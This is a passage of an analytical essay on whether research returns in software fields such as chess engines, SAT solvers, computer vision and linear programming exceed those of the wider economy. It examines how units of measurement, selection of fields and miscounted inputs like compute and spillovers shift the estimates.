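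Medicine has no entry because its output does not grow exponentially. American life expectancy has risen by about 1.8 years per decade since 1950, which is a shrinking percentage gain, so any r would depend on whether one defined constant progress in years or in percent. For cancer, the years of life saved per published clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. An economist with only the first ten years of data would have concluded that ideas were getting easier to find.

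Erdil and colleagues say that the economy-wide data only weakly tie progress to the measured research, and that a similar doubt applies to the other cases in the study. The table is therefore best read as a comparison of how fast output and research grew over the same period.

On that reading, the dividing line is between computing and everything else. One plausible reason is that computing has had more room to improve. Average yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while chip density doubled about every two years for more than four decades. A plant can only use the light and water that reach it, whereas early transistors were far larger than physics requires. Forethought points out that r must be zero at a fundamental limit, where more research brings no gain, so returns should be higher far from the limit than close to it. This version of the abundance argument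 applies to chips as well as software, and it implies that the abundance is temporary.

### Why a whole economy can return less than its parts

Several mechanisms could make the economy's r lower than that of a typical field within it, without any field being short of ideas.

Total research can grow faster than research on each product because the number of products also grows. Suppose the total number of researchers grows by 5% a year and the number of product lines by 3%. Research on each line then grows by only 2% a year. If each line improves by 1.5% a year, the return within a line is 0.75, but dividing the same 1.5% by the growth in total research gives 0.3. In the late 1990s, several economists used this to argue that research productivity might be constant for each product even though it was falling in the aggregate. Bloom and colleagues used narrow data partly to test that argument.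 They found that research per crop and per firm had also risen quickly, and that productivity had fallen in more than 85% of the firms. Growth in the number of products may lower the aggregate return somewhat, but it cannot explain why the return for corn is so low.

Sectors also combine differently from the parts of a program. Two improvements to the same program multiply, so their returns add. An improvement in one industry raises the economy's productivity only in proportion to that industry's size, so the economy's return is an average of its industries' returns, weighted by size. Chips with a return of 5 would add only 0.05 to the economy's r if they made up 1% of it. The average also has to include cases of slow progress with steep diminishing returns, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that education and the speed of airplanes may be examples. The narrow cases studied do not represent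 these evenly. Bloom and colleagues report only cases where they could match an output to the research behind it, and they gave up on the falling price of light because too many kinds of research had contributed to it.

Firms can also grow when their new products take sales from rivals. This growth counts as output in the data on firms but cancels out across the economy. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted toward research meant to protect their market position, which would use up research without raising productivity.

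### The dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find

Another possible reason for the economy's low returns is that markets have become worse at putting ideas to use. Asterisk presents this as a challenge to the whole story of falling research productivity. Its main evidence is *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2025), a US Census Bureau working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research also released in 2026. Fort and colleagues linked records of American firms to the patents they filed, so they could count inventions directly instead of inferring them from growth.

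According to Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by about 50% since 1977. The ratio varies too much for Fort and colleagues to be sure that it rose, but it clearly did not fall as research productivity did in the earlier work. To check that newer patents were not just more trivial, they counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Firms now produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977. However, the average patent's effect on its owner's stock price has fallen, so investors seem to expect less profit from each invention.

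Asterisk combines this with evidence that less productive firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones. The average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but economy-wide productivity is weighted by market share, so its growth has slowed.

If this account is right, the figures of 0.25 to 0.32 understate how easily research outside software produces ideas. The software estimates would look high partly because they measure inventions, while the figure for the economy measures how markets used inventions.

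Patent counts cannot settle the value of r, though. Suppose that research yields a constant number of patents per dollar, and that productivity is proportional to the stock of patents raised to the power 0.3. Patents per dollar then never fall, but each doubling of cumulative research brings only 0.3 doublings of productivity, because each new patent is a smaller fraction of the existing stock. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since Bloom and colleagues ask about exponential growth.

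Corn gives a rough test of how much of the gap between crops and software slow adoption could explain. Between 1969 and 2009, research on corn seed grew 23-fold, and research on seed and crop protection together grew fivefold. Average yields rose by only about 70%. If the return to corn research had been one, the best available seed would have improved at least fivefold, and farmers would have left most of that improvement unused for decades. Slow adoption may explain some of the gap, but hardly most of it.

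### Algorithms that did not improve

The five software fields were also already known for fast progress. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, a 2021 survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, covers a broader sample, tracing many classes of algorithms over several decades. According to Forethought's summary, close to half of the classes had basically no gain in efficiency on problems with very large amounts of data. Around a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years on average, and around another quarter doubled in less than a year.

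Forethought starts from the median gain of 28% a year. It measures research input by the growth of programming employment and computer science degrees in the United States, which rose by factors of 12 to 25 between 1970 and 2014, or about 7% a year. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an r of about 4. Forethought calls the assumptions questionable and advises being especially cautious about the result.

Nearly half of the classes did not improve, so the median is close to the rate of the slowest class that did. If slightly more classes had failed to improve, the median would have been zero, and so would r. Applying the same 7% to every class gives returns near zero for about half of them, between roughly 3 and 10 for around a quarter, and above 10 for the rest. Hardly any are near one. These numbers are crude, since nobody knows how much research went into each class, but they show no typical return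 for software.

The survey also suggests that the five fields are a selected group. If half of all classes of algorithms do not improve, the chance that five chosen at random would all improve is only about 3%. Researchers did not choose these five at random, because they measure the rate of progress only in fields that have made some. The comparison is loose, since linear programming software contains many algorithms rather than a single class. Still, a sample that leaves out the fields with no progress can only show what returns look like where software ideas have been plentiful, not that they are plentiful in general.

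Crop yields are also a famous case of progress, yet their estimated returns to research are among the lowest on record. Choosing fields known for progress therefore doesn't guarantee high returns, and the high software estimates still need an explanation beyond selection.

A defender of the abundance argument can reply that an active field is the right comparison for AI. An algorithm may stop improving because mathematicians have proved that nothing faster exists, or because nobody is working on it. Neither case is much evidence about a field with a rapidly growing workforce and a recent record of large gains. Researchers in such a field can also replace an algorithm that has stopped improving, so the field can keep improving as long as some part of it can be improved or replaced. Stockfish's developers made such a replacement in 2020 when they added a neural network, and vision researchers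 moved through a series of network designs after AlexNet.

This reply is reasonable for a forecast of the next few years. If AI software has been improving quickly, other fields that have been improving quickly are better guides than an algorithm that nobody has worked on since the 1970s. The reply is weaker for longer forecasts, because we can only identify an active field by its past progress, and some of the classes of algorithm that no longer improve presumably improved quickly at first.

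Forethought accepts that r for AI software will eventually fall, but argues that the limit is probably far away because human abilities vary widely and people are presumably not the most intelligent beings possible. It also expects that the first AI systems able to do all AI research will need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave much room for greater efficiency. These arguments concern the distance to the limit and do not establish how quickly returns decline on the way there.

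## Explanation two: progress is measured in units that raise the number

Returns to research depend on the unit used to measure output. For the same chips and the same research, the growth-rate ratio for Moore's law is about 5 if engineers count transistors per square millimeter, but about 2.5 if they count the transistors that fit along one millimeter. Each doubling in the first unit is only half a doubling in the second.

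The general rule follows from the Jones law. Suppose someone replaces the output measure A with B = A^k, where k is any positive number. B grows k times as fast as A, and substituting B into the law gives

growth rate of B = kθ × B^(−β/k) × I^λ

This is the Jones law again, with the same lambda but with beta divided by k. Since r is lambda divided by beta, r and the growth-rate ratio both become k times as large. Any positive r can therefore end up above or below one, depending on k. The chess estimate of 0.825 rises above one for any k above about 1.2, and the SAT estimate of 3.5 falls below one for any k under about 0.28.

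The data can't show which k is right. In the chess model that Erdil and colleagues fitted, the noise terms rescale with the output, so the model fits equally well in any of these units. The test of whether research input matters also gives the same p-value, and the standard error of r changes in proportion to r.

Erdil and colleagues offer a principle for choosing the output measure. The Jones law is appropriate if exponentially growing research should eventually produce exponential growth in output. This can help decide between a quantity, its logarithm and its exponential, but not between a quantity and its square, because if one grows exponentially, so does the other. The theory fixes k only when the software does its own research, since A then has to count researchers.

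In practice k enters when researchers convert performance into software efficiency, which they rarely observe directly. They measure a rating, an accuracy or a number of solved problems, and work out how much extra computation would have brought the same improvement. The number of efficiency doublings is the gain in performance divided by the gain from one doubling of computation. If doubling computation improves performance only slightly, a modest improvement in a program counts as a large gain in efficiency.

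### What a doubling of computation is worth in chess

Erdil and colleagues convert a rating gain of E Elo points into an efficiency gain of exp(E / 142.987). This makes a doubling of computation worth about 99 Elo, enough for the stronger side to score about 64%. If a doubling is actually worth d Elo, the same rating gains represent 99/d times as many doublings of efficiency, and the estimated return r becomes about 82/d. The return in chess is therefore one or more if a doubling is worth 82 Elo or less.

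The constant almost certainly comes from measurements of one-minute games. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish project's wiki, lists the Elo gained from speedups of up to about 5%. A 1% speedup is worth 2.10 Elo when each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and 1.43 Elo when each side has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. The one-minute figure implies 143 Elo for each multiplication of speed by e (about 2.72), which matches the constant. These numbers depend on the hardware, according to the page. Erdil and colleagues apply this slope to a total efficiency gain of thirtyfold or more.

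Large speedups are worth less per doubling than small ones. Stockfish's developers gave one copy of the program eight times as much time as another, starting from one-minute games, and it won by 218 Elo, or 73 per doubling. Starting from ten-second games, the advantage was about 393 Elo, or 131 per doubling. (They did not measure the 393 directly. It is the sum of two matches, which the developers use in the same way to calculate how well the program runs on several processor threads.)

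Other programs show the same decline. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, one contributor analyzed tests of the program Komodo. Going from 3 to 6 seconds per move gained about 90 Elo, and going from 30 to 60 seconds gained about 70. He summarized the value of a doubling as 100 × t^(−0.15) Elo, where t is seconds per move on a newer processor. At 40 moves in two hours, a pace for serious human games, the formula gives 46 Elo per doubling.

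| Test | Elo per doubling of computation | r for chess at that value |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, small speedups, 10-second games | 146 | 0.56 |
| Stockfish, eight times the time, from 10-second games | about 131 | 0.62 |
| Stockfish, small speedups, 60-second games (matches the published conversion) | 99 | 0.83 |
| Komodo, 3 to 6 seconds per move | 90 | 0.91 |
| Stockfish, eight times the time, from 60-second games | 73 | 1.13 |
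| Komodo, 30 to 60 seconds per move | 70 | 1.17 |
| Komodo formula, 40 moves in two hours | 46 | 1.78 |

Chess programmers had an older rule that doubling a program's speed adds 50 to 70 Elo, which would put r between about 1.2 and 1.6. That rule is not reliable either. Osterlund reports in *Elo versus speed* that rewriting his program in another language made it about twice as fast, and that it seemed to gain far more Elo than the rule predicts.

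One reason for the decline is that strong programs with plenty of time draw most of their games, which narrows the rating gaps between them. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, another TalkChess thread, contributors argue that the decline is much smaller if draws are excluded. The choice of opening positions has a similar effect. In Stockfish's tests, version 17 beat version 14 by 164 Elo in one-minute games from one collection of openings and by only 72 from another. Games were played in pairs, and 15% of pairs ended level with the first collection, compared with 62% with the second. Under the conversion that Erdil and colleagues used, the same improvement would be a threefold gain in efficiency with the first collection and a 1.65-fold gain with the second.

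A more direct method is to give the older version extra time until the two versions play equally well. *Useful data* reports that version 14 needed about 6 times as much time as version 17 in ten-second games and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. The rating gap was about 165 Elo at both speeds, which the published conversion would translate to an efficiency gain of a little over threefold. If the whole chess record converted at the one-minute rate, r would be about 2. The factor of 16 looks like an extrapolation, since the largest handicap in the raw data is eightfold. But version 17 still won by 46 Elo at that handicap, so the true factor is above 8, which puts r above 1.5.

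The same method gives a different answer for older versions. The 32-fold gain from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 in the LessWrong experiment fits the published record if growth compounds once a year. If the 55% is instead a continuous rate, the conversion overstated the gain, and r would be about 0.65.

The difference between old and new versions may be real, because a doubling adds less Elo to a stronger program. In five-second games with Stockfish versions 7 to 15, a 20% time advantage added 38 Elo to version 7 and 25 to version 15. With one of the three collections of openings, the decline was smaller, from 33 to 26. An Elo point gained recently therefore represents a larger efficiency gain than one gained ten years ago, but a constant conversion treats them as equal. Part of the slowdown that Erdil and colleagues found in Stockfish's progress may come from using a constant conversion, and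 correcting for it would probably raise r.

Older comparisons of hardware and software in chess have the same weakness. According to Hernandez and Brown, Grace took the rating gain from a hardware doubling from the literature and credited the remaining gains to software, so a lower figure for a doubling would have left more for software. Erdil and Besiroglu summarize experiments by Tom Adamczewski, which found that hardware was about twice as important as software over the history of chess programs. If hardware speed doubled every two years, that would mean a software doubling every four years, much slower than in Stockfish's record.

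Whether the chess estimate falls below one therefore depends on game length. Stockfish's record would probably give returns above one in games much longer than a minute.

### Two rates for computer vision

The 9-month doubling time for vision is also a quotient. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how much accuracy improves each year if computation stays fixed, and how much it improves when computation grows. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the growth rate of efficiency. As in chess, any error in the second estimate therefore changes the estimated rate of software progress.

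Hernandez and Brown avoided this division by holding accuracy at AlexNet's level, but their 16-month doubling time, which gives a growth-rate ratio of about 0.82, also depends on choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, the doubling time about 18 months, and the ratio about 0.73. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the training step size more smoothly for the newer networks. This hardly changed final accuracy but often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold, which is one or two of the five and a half doublings in the whole record.

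Erdil and Besiroglu object that AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target. They also argue that retraining old networks with modern software libraries hides some of the progress. Their appendix gives halving times for a range of targets. The last column of the table divides the 13-month doubling time of the vision author count by each halving time.

| Target accuracy | Halving time of training computation | Growth-rate ratio |
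|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 1.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 1.7 |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 1.9 |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 2.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 months | about 19 |

The ratio of 19 is an extreme case of the distortion that a hard target causes, and isn't believable as a figure for the field. The easy target also explains less of the disagreement than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest. AlexNet's accuracy on this measure was about 63%, and near that level their own estimate is under 8 months, half of what Hernandez and Brown measured.

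Hernandez and Brown believe their own figure is too low for another reason. Measuring efficiency against a fixed target leaves out the progress needed to reach that target for the first time. They guess that scaling up an earlier game-playing program to AlphaGo's level could have taken a thousand times as much computation or more, and later efficiency gains at that level would not include this saving. Their rate is measured more directly, but it covers a narrower kind of progress.

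### Where the SAT rate comes from

Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers from a single sentence in another paper's abstract and the two-year doubling of Moore's law. They describe such doubling times as coarse averages and note that solvers have improved much faster on some SAT problems and much more slowly on others.

The experiment behind the sentence, from *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020), compared two virtual teams and did not measure a doubling time. One team was three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 server. The other was three solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor. Each solver attempted the same 200 problems, with 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. The table gives the number solved, including the results for old solvers on the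 old computer and new solvers on the new one.

| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of the three old solvers | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of the three new solvers | | 124 | 198 |

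The teams tied at 124 problems when a problem counted as solved if at least one member solved it. On average, the new solvers on the old computer did better, solving 94 problems against 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. This supports the claim that software mattered at least as much as hardware on these problems, but converting the result into a doubling time requires knowing how much faster the hardware had become.

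Moore's law probably overstates the hardware speedup. A doubling every two years from 1997 to 2018 would make a computer about 1,400 times as fast. But Moore's law describes the number of transistors, many of which went into extra cores that the solvers could not use because they ran on a single thread. The newer processor ran at 3 GHz, about 6.4 times the clock speed of the old one, though it also did more work per cycle. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Thorsten Koch and co-authors estimated a 20-fold hardware speedup for linear programming over about the same two decades.

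If hardware also made SAT solvers 20 times as fast, and software matched it, software efficiency would have doubled about every 4.6 years. The growth-rate ratio for SAT would then be about 1.8 instead of 4.17, close to the ratios for vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming. This correction is rough because the 20-fold figure is for a different kind of program, but most of the gap between SAT and the other fields may come from using Moore's law to measure speed.

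Whether hardware or software seems to have mattered more depends on which solvers are compared. Grasp solved only three more problems on a computer twenty years newer, while Glucose solved 106 on the old computer, 30 more than Grasp on the new one, so software mattered far more in that comparison. But siege solved 93 problems on the new computer and MapleSat only 77 on the old one, so hardware mattered more in that case. Fichte and colleagues have no good explanation for MapleSat's poor result, although they suspect that its developers tuned it closely to modern machines. They also warn that their findings may not hold for other sets of problems.

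### Linear programs and mixed-integer programs

The linear programming rate comes from Koch and co-authors' 2022 paper, *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They ran new solvers on old hardware and old solvers on new hardware, as Fichte and colleagues did for SAT. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also describes the work as comparing solvers from 2020 and around 2001. Erdil and colleagues instead list the dates as 1998 to 2018. This barely affects the output rate, since both periods last about twenty years, but if they counted authors over those dates, their research input starts about three years too early.

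The choice of problem makes much more difference. Koch and co-authors found that over twenty years, software had become about 9 times as fast on linear programs and about 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The mixed-integer gain is a doubling every 3.5 years, which raises the growth-rate ratio from 1.5 to about 2.7 with the same author counts. The two gains overlap because a mixed-integer solver solves many linear programs along the way, so faster linear programming speeds it up too.

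Other measurements of mixed-integer progress are far higher. Robert Bixby, the head of the solver company Gurobi, tested successive commercial solvers on 1,892 problems from industry and academia. Hernandez and Brown found from his results that speed had doubled every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a similar total, a 780,000-fold gain from software between 1991 and 2015. With the author counts for linear programming, a 13-month doubling time would give a ratio of almost 9.

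Hernandez and Brown caution that Bixby had an incentive to show rapid progress, and that they know of no related field that progressed more over the same period. The comparison with author counts is also loose, because the years differ. But the range is still wide in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which puts the combined gain from software and hardware since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. The low end matches Koch and co-authors' figures of 20-fold from hardware and 50-fold from software. If hardware contributed 20-fold, the high end implies a 50,000-fold gain from software.

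### Gains that grow with the size of the problem

These figures can differ so much partly because a better algorithm often saves more on larger problems. Suppose an old method takes n² steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes n steps. The new method is a thousand times as fast when n is a thousand, and a million times as fast when n is a million. If every improvement in the field worked this way, testing on problems of size one million instead of one thousand would square the measured efficiency gain and double r.

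For example, Stockfish's developers count how many positions each version examines to reach a given depth, the number of moves it searches ahead. Version 10 examines about 7 times as many positions as version 17 to reach depth 20, 21 times as many to reach depth 30, and 338 times as many to reach depth 49. The efficiency gain at depth 49 contains about three times as many doublings as the gain at depth 20, so the choice of depth alone could triple r. Newer versions skip more moves on the way to a given depth, so depth is not the same as playing strength, but the measured gain can still depend strongly on the size of the search.

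New methods can also be worse on small problems. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy shrank a modern image network until it used no more computation than a network from 1989. At that scale, the modern design performed poorly and was no improvement on the older one. Users tend to take on larger problems as hardware gets cheaper, so some of what looks like software progress may depend on hardware progress.

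The multiplier is undefined when the old program can't solve a problem at all. Fichte and colleagues included programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, which implement several generations of SAT methods in a uniform style. The program using the main method of the early 1990s solved 6 problems on the 1999 computer and 4 on the 2019 computer. Knuth's version of the method that replaced it solved 31 on the 1999 computer and 98 on the 2019 computer. The older method gained nothing from twenty years of hardware improvements, so we can't work out from these results how many hardware doublings would equal the change of method.

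Researchers deal with such problems in ways that limit the measured gain. Bixby recorded 30,000 seconds whenever a solver ran out of time, which made early solvers look better than they were. Fichte and colleagues left out recent competition problems, some of which were too large to copy to the old computer and run. Both choices are reasonable, but they leave out some of the largest improvements, so the values of r are probably too low for the hardest problems. They may be too high for easy problems, which old programs already solved quickly.

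### Computation, samples and running time

Even for a fixed problem, efficiency can mean the computation used in training (the vision estimate), the samples of experience needed (reinforcement learning), or the time a finished program takes to run (chess, SAT solving and linear programming). One of these can improve while another gets worse.

Hernandez and Brown split their vision result into the number of passes through the training images and the computation per pass. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, but 2.6 times as much computation per pass. ShuffleNet (2017) needed 3.8 times fewer passes and 5.5 times less computation per pass. From GoogLeNet to ShuffleNet, total computing efficiency rose from 4.3 to 21 times AlexNet's, while data efficiency fell from 11 to 3.8 times. An estimate based only on data efficiency would therefore have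 found no progress over those years, and so no positive return to research.

The published reinforcement learning estimate of 1.58 measures progress in samples, and a program can learn from fewer samples by doing more computation on each one. If newer methods did this, returns measured in computation would be lower than 1.58.

Progress can also be measured in money. In a public competition, the cost of training a network to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used design, fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The number of operations needed to reach that accuracy fell only tenfold in four years. The drop in cost also reflects cheaper cloud services and better use of the hardware, so it measures more than progress in software.

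### The comparison with the whole economy

Measuring progress by the computation saved raises the estimate especially far when performance responds weakly to computation. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, when computation is the main limit on accuracy, the error rate falls roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.154, so halving the errors takes about 90 times as much computation. If output were instead the inverse of the error rate, so that halving the errors counted as one doubling, k would be 0.154 and the vision estimate would fall from 1.44 to about 0.22, slightly below the estimates for the US economy.

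For chess, a similar unit is the odds of scoring against a fixed opponent, which the Elo system defines as 10^(E/400). In this unit, the published estimate falls from 0.825 to about 0.68. This change is much smaller than the one for vision because extra computation helps a chess program more than it helps an image classifier.

Neither unit is clearly right for a comparison with the economy. Economists measure output by its value, and halving an image classifier's errors could far more than double its value to a hospital but add almost nothing for someone sorting holiday photos. A fair comparison would need an estimate of how much value each doubling of software efficiency adds, which the published software estimates do not include.

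## Explanation three: research inputs are miscounted

The estimates for vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming all use the number of authors as research input. Software research also uses computers, ideas from other fields and the work of people who never publish. Leaving these out doesn't necessarily change r, though. Suppose a count includes half of a field's researchers every year. The count grows at the same rate as the true number, so the growth-rate ratio is still correct. In the Jones law, the missing half changes only theta.

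A missing input biases the estimate of r only if it grew at a different rate from the counted one. If it grew faster, total input grew faster than the count, so the estimate is too high. If it grew more slowly, the estimate is too low.

Economists often combine two inputs, such as people (L) and compute (C), in the Cobb-Douglas form:

I = L^(1−w) × C^w

growth rate of I = (1−w) × growth rate of L + w × growth rate of C

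Here w is the weight of compute, between zero and one. Total input grows at a weighted average of the two rates, so the corrected growth-rate ratio lies between the ratio for people alone and the ratio for compute alone. If both inputs grow at the same rate, w does not affect the ratio. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) states the same condition for the US economy, where most studies leave out laboratory equipment.

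### Compute for experiments

The obvious missing input in software is the compute researchers use to test their ideas. Erdil and colleagues cite it as an example of how analysts can mismeasure research input, but their author counts don't include it.

Suppose, for illustration, that compute has half the weight and grew at the pace of Moore's law, about 0.35 a year as a continuous rate. For SAT solvers, the published figures imply that the number of authors grew at 0.083 a year and efficiency at 0.35. Total input then grew at the average of the author and compute rates, about 0.215, and the ratio falls from 4.17 to about 1.6. For linear programming, it falls from 1.51 to about 0.5. The table applies the same assumptions to all four fields. Its last column gives the compute doubling time at which the ratio would be one.

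| Field | Growth of efficiency per year | Growth of authors per year | Ratio, authors only | Ratio, half weight on compute at Moore's-law pace | Compute doubling time that gives a ratio of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 0.35 | 0.083 | 4.17 | 1.6 | 14 months |
| Linear programming | 0.11 | 0.073 | 1.51 | 0.5 | 4.7 years |
| Computer vision | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.9 | 7 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.9 | 8 months |

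The correction raises the ratio for vision and reinforcement learning because their author counts grew faster than Moore's law. But compute for AI research also grew faster than Moore's law. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest AI training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling about every four months. If compute for all vision research had grown that fast, the ratio would be about 0.7.

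However, the largest runs are a poor guide to how much compute most researchers had. Hernandez and Brown also report that private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion to $40 billion over the same years. If compute budgets grew in proportion to that investment and each dollar bought more compute at the pace of Moore's law, compute grew at about 0.64 a year. This happens to match the growth in the number of vision authors, so the ratio would stay at 1.45. Startup investment pays for much more than vision experiments, so this figure is rough, but it shows that compute in vision could have grown very fast without biasing the estimate.

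Linear programming is much more sensitive to the weight on compute. Its efficiency grew so slowly that, if compute grew at Moore's-law pace, a weight of only 14% brings the ratio down to one. The weight is probably well below that in AI, since a developer can test a solver on an ordinary server. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in their November 2025 newsletter, put the weight at about two thirds for OpenAI. With a weight of 20%, the ratio would be about 0.9 for linear programming and about 2.6 for SAT.

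Moore's law may also be the wrong growth rate. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports a 20-fold hardware speedup, which is only 0.15 a year. If compute has half the weight and grows at that rate, the ratio for linear programming is about one instead of 0.5. For SAT, the published output rate is itself Moore's law, so the illustration assumes Moore's law in both the numerator and the denominator. Using the 20-fold figure in both gives about 1.3. But developers may have bought more machines as well as faster ones, in which case their compute grew faster than the speed of a single computer.

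Chess is weak evidence that missing compute inflates the other estimates. It is the only field with a central estimate below one, and its research input, a count of test runs, captures at least some of the compute. But the growth-rate ratio for chess is 2.4, higher than for any other field except SAT, so the low estimate comes from fitting the Jones law rather than from the choice of input. The count is also an imperfect measure of compute because it treats short and long tests as equal.

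### How closely software has followed hardware

If software research depends heavily on compute, software should improve faster where and when hardware does. Grace found that, for the tasks she studied, gains from software had been 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. If compute were the only research input and grew in step with hardware, r would be the number of software doublings per hardware doubling, or between 0.5 and 1 by Grace's figures.

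The next table makes this calculation for several records. In the SAT row, the hardware rate is an assumed doubling every two years.

| Record | Software gain | Hardware gain | Software doublings per hardware doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT competitions, 2007 to 2011 (Grace) | 5% to 15% a year | 41% a year | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Linear programming, about 2001 to 2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 9-fold | 20-fold | 0.7 |
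| Chess, four decades (Grace) | about half of all progress | about half of all progress | about 1 |
| Mixed-integer programming, about 2001 to 2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 50-fold | 20-fold | 1.3 |
| Training an image classifier, 2012 to 2019 (Hernandez and Brown) | 44-fold | 11-fold | 1.6 |
| Mixed-integer programming, 21 years (Hernandez and Brown) | about 700,000-fold | about 1,500-fold | 1.8 |

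Most of these values are within a factor of two of one. If hardware has set the pace of software research, the two would tend to double at similar rates, which would help explain why so many estimates of r fall near one.

The match is loose, however, since SAT solvers in the competitions improved far more slowly than hardware and commercial mixed-integer solvers improved far faster. Grace also warns that reports of fast progress attract attention, and she advises treating many of her estimates as optimistic. Her software figures for chess and Go are what is left after subtracting hardware's contribution, so they depend on her hardware estimates.

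There is also direct evidence that hardware helps software improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites Robert Bixby's review of linear programming between 1985 and 1995, when faster computers made it possible to implement more advanced algorithms and solve larger problems. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that software and hardware may improve in complementary ways, citing computer scientist Sara Hooker's essay "The Hardware Lottery." Hooker uses the phrase to describe a research idea succeeding because it suits the available hardware, while other ideas, possibly just as good, are held back until suitable hardware exists.

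This kind of dependence can exist even if developers run no more experiments, because a method that is useless on a slow computer becomes worth publishing once its users have fast ones. The input missing from the count is then the speed of ordinary computers, which grows even in a field whose researchers work with pencil and paper.

### What research capital does to the economy-wide estimates

Growiec and colleagues tested whether capital matters to research in general. They measured US research capital, such as laboratory equipment and computers, by adding up yearly investment and depreciating it by 15% a year. They estimated how capital and researchers combined to produce patent applications between 1968 and 2019. Capital grew by 3.4% a year, patent applications by 3.2% and research labor by only 2.1%. After accounting for capital, they found that research productivity fluctuated around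 a constant level. They conclude that ideas have not become harder to find but need more equipment, which is scarce.

Part of this result comes from how Growiec and colleagues measured output. Patent applications per researcher rose by about 1.1% a year even before any adjustment for capital, so missing inputs are not the main reason their result differs from the falling productivity that Bloom and colleagues reported. Growiec and colleagues found a similar kind of decline when they divided patent applications by the stock of existing patents, which treats an idea as a proportional improvement. But they also repeated their analysis with a measure of productivity growth and with breakthrough patents, and report that the results largely held.

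Growiec and colleagues' estimate of how easily capital and labor replace each other matters more for software. They put this elasticity of substitution at 0.7 to 0.8. A value of one gives the Cobb-Douglas form, and below one the two inputs are complements, so the slower-growing input increasingly holds back research.

If software is similar, the earlier corrections for SAT and linear programming are too large. In the illustration, compute grew much faster than the number of authors, so people would become the constraint. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.75 and the two inputs start with equal weight, the weight of compute in SAT research falls from 50% to about 14% over 21 years, and the ratio is a little over 2 instead of 1.6. For linear programming, the ratio is about 0.7 instead of 0.5. Complementarity therefore weakens the argument that omitting compute inflated the estimates in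 fields where author counts grew slowly.

### Ideas from neighboring fields

Ho and Whitfill argue that missing inputs may have made the estimates too low. Software researchers take ideas from other fields, an effect economists call spillovers. For example, today's language models use residual connections, shortcuts that let a signal skip layers of a network, and the idea owes much to computer vision research. Counting only papers on language leaves out that research, and counting only the staff and compute at AI companies leaves out the academic research those companies draw on.

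Ho and Whitfill expect that both researchers and compute have grown more slowly in academia than at AI companies. Adding academia would then lower the growth of total input and raise r. But they add that ideas from outside the companies may be less useful, because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest systems. If so, the missing input is small and correcting for it would change little.

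Spillovers do not always raise the estimate of r, but they do when a slow-growing field borrows from a fast-growing one, because a count of the field's own researchers understates the growth of input. Chess may be an example. The neural network that the Stockfish developers added in 2020 came out of a much larger and faster-growing area of research, which the number of chess tests doesn't measure. In the fitted model, the resulting jump in efficiency counts as luck.

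The choice of which neighboring research to count matters most in young fields. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess, where an analyst could count only the people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. When a field is new, the narrow count often grows far faster because it starts from a lower base.

For example, suppose a new field grows from 10 specialists to 1,000 in ten years, while the wider community around it grows from 1,000 to 2,000. Software efficiency doubles ten times. The number of specialists doubles 6.6 times, so counting only them gives a ratio of 1.5. The two groups together grow from 1,010 to 3,000, just under 1.6 doublings, so counting everyone gives a ratio of 6.4. The true ratio depends on how much the wider community's work helps the field. If each outsider contributes 1% as much as a specialist, total input grows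 from the equivalent of 20 specialists to 1,020, and the ratio is about 1.8.

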